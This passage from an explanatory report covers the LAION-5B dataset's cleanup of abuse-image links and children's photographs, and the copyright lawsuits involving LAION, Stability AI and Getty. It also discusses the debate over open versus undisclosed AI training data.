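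The figure of 2,236 is best read as the number of suspicious links LAION could identify. Its wider deletions probably also removed some unlisted material, so Re-LAION-5B may be cleaner than matching alone would have made it. LAION also moved towards Thiel's position on prevention. In December it had defended its "rigorous" filters, but by August it said that current filters alone were not reliable enough and urged other developers to use lists from child-protection bodies.

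### Photographs of children

While LAION was still revising the dataset, it received a different complaint, this one about lawful photographs that would not appear on any list of CSAM. In June, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 pictures of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. In July, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) described another 190 of Australian children. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool. Many of the pictures came from family blogs or schools and did not seem to turn up in ordinary web searches. One was a frame from a YouTube video that its owner had set to "unlisted".

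Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) reports that by September the count had reached 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, and confirms that the photographs were gone from the new release. The organisation had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries. Finding 720 children among so few entries suggests a targeted search, so the result can't be scaled up to the whole dataset. Still, many more identifiable children very likely remain, as Human Rights Watch says.

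LAION describes the exchange differently. It says Human Rights Watch sent 399 links, only some of which led to private information, but that it removed every matching entry anyway. The numbers differ partly because LAION counted links and Human Rights Watch counted children. LAION's log may also leave out a later batch.

They disagreed about the remedy as well. LAION said children and their guardians should get the pictures taken off the web, which it considered the most effective protection. Removing a picture from the web helps because it also stops other scrapers from collecting it, but parents may not know that a school or photographer has posted it, and they may not control the website.

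LAION also disputed that models trained on its data could reproduce personal data verbatim. That denial looks too strong, because *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) cites research in which Stable Diffusion generated almost identical copies of training images when prompted with captions from its training data. Such copying may be rare.

Removing a photograph from the dataset does not prevent future scraping by others, so Human Rights Watch has pressed for legislation. In July 2026, it was still urging Australia, in *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026), to use its planned Children's Online Privacy Code to prohibit the scraping of children's photographs for AI training.

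### What the revision left alone

The new release could not change models that developers had already trained. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway had taken Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of unmaintained models, though a Berkeley researcher had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available. Many people still had copies on their own computers.

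Re-LAION-5B is also a subset of the old dataset. LAION added no links and did not reselect the pairs, so the CLIP threshold and the language skew that Buschek and Thorp criticised remain. LAION still uses Common Crawl as a source. In *LAION Big Video Dataset* (August 2026), Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues presented a collection of 1.3 billion video links drawn from Common Crawl.

In its announcement, LAION thanked Stanford, C3P, IWF and Human Rights Watch for their help but did not mention Knowing Machines. LAION had begun comparing fingerprints in February 2024, a month before "Models All the Way Down" came out, and that investigation treated the CSAM as an alarming but unsurprising discovery that others had already made.

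## Have artists' lawsuits and public criticism made training data more open or less?

Artists had been using LAION-5B as evidence in court for most of 2023 when LAION took it offline that December. LAION has since resumed publishing large datasets. Stability AI, whose early image generators were trained on LAION's data, has stopped naming the datasets it uses. The public can now see less of the data used to train commercial image generators than it could in 2022, but it is hard to show how much of that change is due to the lawsuits.

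### The California and London cases

Anyone who sues over AI training needs a reason to believe that the developer copied their work. If the training data is secret, they may have little evidence except generated images that resemble their own. Stable Diffusion's developers had named LAION-5B as their source, and anyone could search it on Have I Been Trained, so artists could look for their pictures before they sued.

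In January 2023 the American cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, the image-generation company Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt in California. They claimed that the companies had infringed their copyright by training image generators on their work, or by offering products built on such generators. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the suit that October, partly because the other two artists had not registered their copyrights. But he let Andersen's main claim against Stability AI proceed, accepting that her search results on Have I Been Trained, a site for searching LAION's datasets, made it plausible that the developers had trained on her work.

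The artists then filed a fuller complaint that added more plaintiffs and made Runway a defendant. In August 2024 Orrick allowed copyright claims against all four companies to go ahead. One of the artists' theories is that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of its training images, so anyone who distributes the model also distributes the copies. Orrick found this theory plausible enough to let the claims proceed, but he has not decided whether it is true.

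He may not do so for some time. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that he has moved the next major hearing to 29 September 2027 and set no trial date. There he will consider whether the artists can represent a wider class and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. Nearly four years after the artists sued, the case has produced no ruling on whether training on their pictures was lawful.

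The picture agency Getty Images also sued Stability AI in London in January 2023. Stability AI accepted that the training data included at least some of Getty's pictures, and Getty's watermark appeared in some of Stable Diffusion's output. But Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial in June 2025, because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. LAION's index could help Getty identify the pictures, but it didn't record in which country the developers had copied them.

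Getty's remaining copyright argument was that Stability AI had brought an infringing copy into the UK by making the model available there. The High Court rejected this in November 2025, finding that the model does not store copies of the images. Getty won only on narrow trademark points about the watermarks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's attempt to reverse the copyright ruling at the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

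### The Hamburg case against LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION itself. According to Basic Tutorials, a technology site, he found several of his pictures through Have I Been Trained in February 2023, though PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) puts the discovery in April. When he asked LAION to delete them, LAION replied that it held only links and charged him about 900 euros for handling the request.

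Kneschke sued LAION, arguing that it infringed his copyright by downloading a preview of one of his photographs from a stock agency's website in the second half of 2021. LAION had downloaded the preview so that its software could check whether the caption matched the image. Kneschke could not easily accuse LAION of publishing his work, because LAION-5B contains no image files.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024, and the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025 (case 5 U 104/24). The appeal judges agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but found that two exceptions covered the copying. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, summarises their reasoning in a press release that CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces in English.

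Section 44b of the German Copyright Act lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which the Act defines as automated analysis of "one or more" digital works to obtain information. Kneschke's photograph was openly available online, and the judges held that whether a picture matches its caption counts as information, so it didn't matter whether training an AI model on the finished dataset would also count as text and data mining.

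Section 44b also lets rights holders opt out, but for works online the opt-out must be machine-readable. The stock agency had banned bots from its site. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the ban was written in ordinary language, in both the site's terms of service and its source code. The judges were willing to treat the ban as Kneschke's own, but held that he had not shown that a machine could read it in 2021. The date could matter in later cases, because software has since become much better at interpreting ordinary language.

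Section 60d gives research organisations a separate right to copy for text and data mining, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. The judges accepted that LAION was a non-commercial research organisation and that making the dataset was applied research. Commercial developers could also use the dataset, but the court's announcement, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), explains that this made no difference because no private company had a decisive influence over LAION. The question of influence mattered because Stability AI had helped to fund LAION.

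The judges also applied the three-step test in EU law, which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that don't interfere with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. They found no unreasonable harm to Kneschke.

The appeal ruling went further in LAION's favour than the Regional Court's, which had relied only on the research exception in section 60d. It also matters to companies, which can use section 44b but not section 60d.

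Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, his lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, but LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. The words "one or more" in the German definition seem to favour LAION, but the German law implements an EU directive, and the federal judges may have to ask the EU's Court of Justice what the directive means. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described them as "poised" to do so. They will announce their decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). They could refer the question to the EU court, which would postpone a final judgment.

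A recent opinion in another case, a Hungarian publisher's suit against Google, is encouraging for LAION. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the EU court that the questions about training were inadmissible, but discussed them anyway. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar thinks the exception usually covers training on protected works, provided the developer avoids obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the court, and it deals with language models.

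### Newer suits and the role of Knowing Machines

Photographers are still suing developers. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes a 2026 suit in which Evox Productions, which photographs cars, accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its pictures. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed a 3D artist's suit against Meta but allowed the artist to try again. That suit has no apparent connection to LAION.

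Knowing Machines did not prompt the California, London or Hamburg cases, which all began in 2023, before "Models All the Way Down" came out. Neither German court's press release mentions the project, though press releases seldom list the evidence. It is unclear whether any party has cited the project in a filing.

### Why copyright labels are unreliable

Knowing Machines' main contribution on copyright is an essay by Jason Schultz, a law professor who helps lead the project. He used see:set to search LAION-Face, a subset of 40 million images, for the word "copyright". One result was a drawing of Napoleon captioned "Napoleon in profile by Croizier, 1806, copyright McGill University".

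The caption is almost certainly wrong about the copyright. In most countries, copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death. If Croizier drew the picture and died before 1900, protection ended by 1970. Schultz suspects that McGill, a Canadian university with a Napoleon collection, believes it owns a separate copyright in its digital scan. In 1999, a federal court in New York held that an exact copy of a public-domain painting isn't creative enough to have its own copyright. For Canada, Schultz cites a case about originality in general, so the same conclusion is likely there but less certain.

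Captions can also name the wrong owner of a valid copyright. One credits the album cover of *Frampton Comes Alive!* to Ticketmaster, although Schultz says the photographer Richard E. Allen owns the rights. A developer who trusted these captions would leave out a free picture of Napoleon and ask the wrong company for permission to use the album cover.

Schultz picked out individual examples, so they show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often. He doesn't side with the artists or the developers. He has no doubt that many images in LAION's data are under copyright, but thinks that working out which ones, and which uses infringe, often means looking at them one at a time. Even a correct label wouldn't settle whether the copying is allowed under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. This could become a problem for the artists' class action in California,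 which is harder to justify if the court must examine ownership picture by picture.

Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, found that fewer than 0.01% of the images in LAION-5B are clearly licensed for unrestricted use, which means fewer than 585,000 across the whole dataset. The other images do not necessarily infringe anyone's rights. Many may be out of copyright but not labelled as such, and some uses of protected images may be lawful.

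Shcherbakov and colleagues also found that keeping only images with suitable licence information would greatly shrink the dataset and introduce severe bias. They argue that letting creators opt out can be more practical than requiring permission in advance, and distorts the data less. But the form of the opt-out matters. In Kneschke's case, his agency had objected in ordinary language, and the appeal judges gave the objection no effect.

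Some developers have tried to avoid the problem by using images whose legal status is clearer. In 2024 Spawning, the group behind Have I Been Trained, released PD12M, a dataset of 12.4 million images that are in the public domain or whose owners have waived their rights. CommonCanvas collected about 70 million Creative Commons images from Flickr, where users record a licence for each picture, and reported that models trained on them could produce results comparable to those of Stable Diffusion 2.

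The two collections are about 0.2% and 1.2% of the size of LAION-5B. Creative Commons licences can also carry conditions, such as crediting the photographer or avoiding commercial use. Most of the Flickr images lacked useful captions, so the CommonCanvas team generated new ones with a model trained partly on LAION-400M. Although the pictures were clearly licensed, the dataset still had the dependence on other models that Buschek and Thorp describe.

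### The case for open data

LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect and help correct them. It contrasts its work with closed models such as DALL-E and Gemini, and with Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose developers release the models but not the training data.

The record supports LAION's argument that open datasets can be inspected. Outsiders found the hateful captions, the abuse images and the photographs of children because the datasets were public. There is less support for the idea that openness gets problems corrected. The links to abuse images stayed public for more than a year and a half, and LAION could not recall the copies that others had already downloaded.

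Communia's *LAION vs Kneschke* (2024) applies the argument to the Hamburg case. Communia, which campaigns for the public domain, points out that Kneschke could not have known LAION had used his pictures if it had kept its dataset private. It adds that without LAION-5B, companies could have built private datasets that raised all the same problems. This is plausible, since OpenAI had already kept CLIP's training data private.

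Communia also thought Kneschke had sued the wrong party and would have done better against a commercial developer such as Stability AI. That view depended on the agency's plain-language ban being a valid opt-out, as the Regional Court had seemed to think. The appeal ruling makes such a claim much harder, at least for pictures a developer copied in 2021.

Communia's article first appeared on Open Future's blog, so the two organisations should not count as independent voices. In its comment on "Models All the Way Down", Open Future treated the investigation as support for its campaign for dataset transparency under the EU's AI Act. It also noted that the investigators, though critical of LAION, credited it for publishing its data. Knowing Machines and the open-data advocates largely agree that LAION deserves this credit.

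The lawsuits have not stopped LAION from publishing. Besides its video dataset of August 2026, LAION has released LAION-Audio-XL, a web-scale collection of sounds with text descriptions, and five models under the name CLAP2. The Hamburg rulings may have made such work safer in Germany. But Communia cautions that the research exception covers copying and generally does not allow publishing the copies. Publishing only links avoids this problem, which may still affect datasets that include the works themselves.

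### The critics' reply

Being able to see a dataset does not give people control over the work of theirs that it includes. Kneschke found his photographs because LAION's dataset was open, but he could not get LAION to delete them when he asked. The artists in California learned of the copying only after it had happened.

Openness does not make data safe either. In *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI*, Salvaggio (2024) objects that LAION collected its data without consulting child-safety experts, and that warnings from Birhane and other researchers did not lead to action. The second criticism is a little harsh, since LAION improved its tagging after Birhane's first audit. He also sees a contradiction in calls for open datasets, because researchers need access to audit them, but the same access could let others build models for deepfakes or harassment.

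Even so, Salvaggio prefers datasets that independent researchers can audit over secret ones. His disagreement with LAION is mostly about what its developers should have done before they published.

### What developers disclose now

The clearest loss of access followed the Stanford report. Salvaggio wrote that within two weeks several websites had taken down their tools for exploring LAION's data. He accepted the reason, since nobody wants a search tool that leads people to abuse images, but found it ironic that the removals also took away the means of examining the dataset.

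He called it "literally impossible" for artists to check whether developers were using their work. That was an overstatement, because anyone who still had a copy of the data could check. Buschek and Thorp published their counts in March 2024, while LAION-5B was offline, and Human Rights Watch was still finding children's photographs in it that summer. But an artist who had relied on a search page was unlikely to have a copy or know how to query one. The revised dataset only partly restored access, because LAION asks users for an affiliation before they can download it.

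Stability AI has disclosed less about its training data since 2022. In November of that year, it named a subset of LAION-5B as the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Its July 2023 paper on a successor, SDXL, mentions only an "internal dataset". The October 2024 description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 refers to synthetic data and filtered, publicly available data, but doesn't name a dataset either.

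The change therefore came after Andersen and Getty had sued but before the Stanford report and "Models All the Way Down", so neither publication can have started it. The lawsuits could have, because Orrick's first ruling shows how a named, searchable dataset can help a plaintiff. The industry also took the legal risk seriously. Salvaggio quotes the investment firm a16z as warning that copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models.

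None of this proves why Stability AI stopped naming its data. It may also have wanted to keep useful information from competitors, and OpenAI had withheld CLIP's training data two years before the first of these suits. Litigation probably added to an existing habit of secrecy.

The lawsuits could still reveal some information, since American plaintiffs can demand documents about training data, but courts often keep these documents confidential. Legislation is a more direct route to disclosure. Salvaggio welcomed an American bill, introduced around the time of the Stanford report, that would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for disclosing training data. Congress did not pass it before the session ended. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but photographers can't use a summary to check whether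 a particular picture was included.
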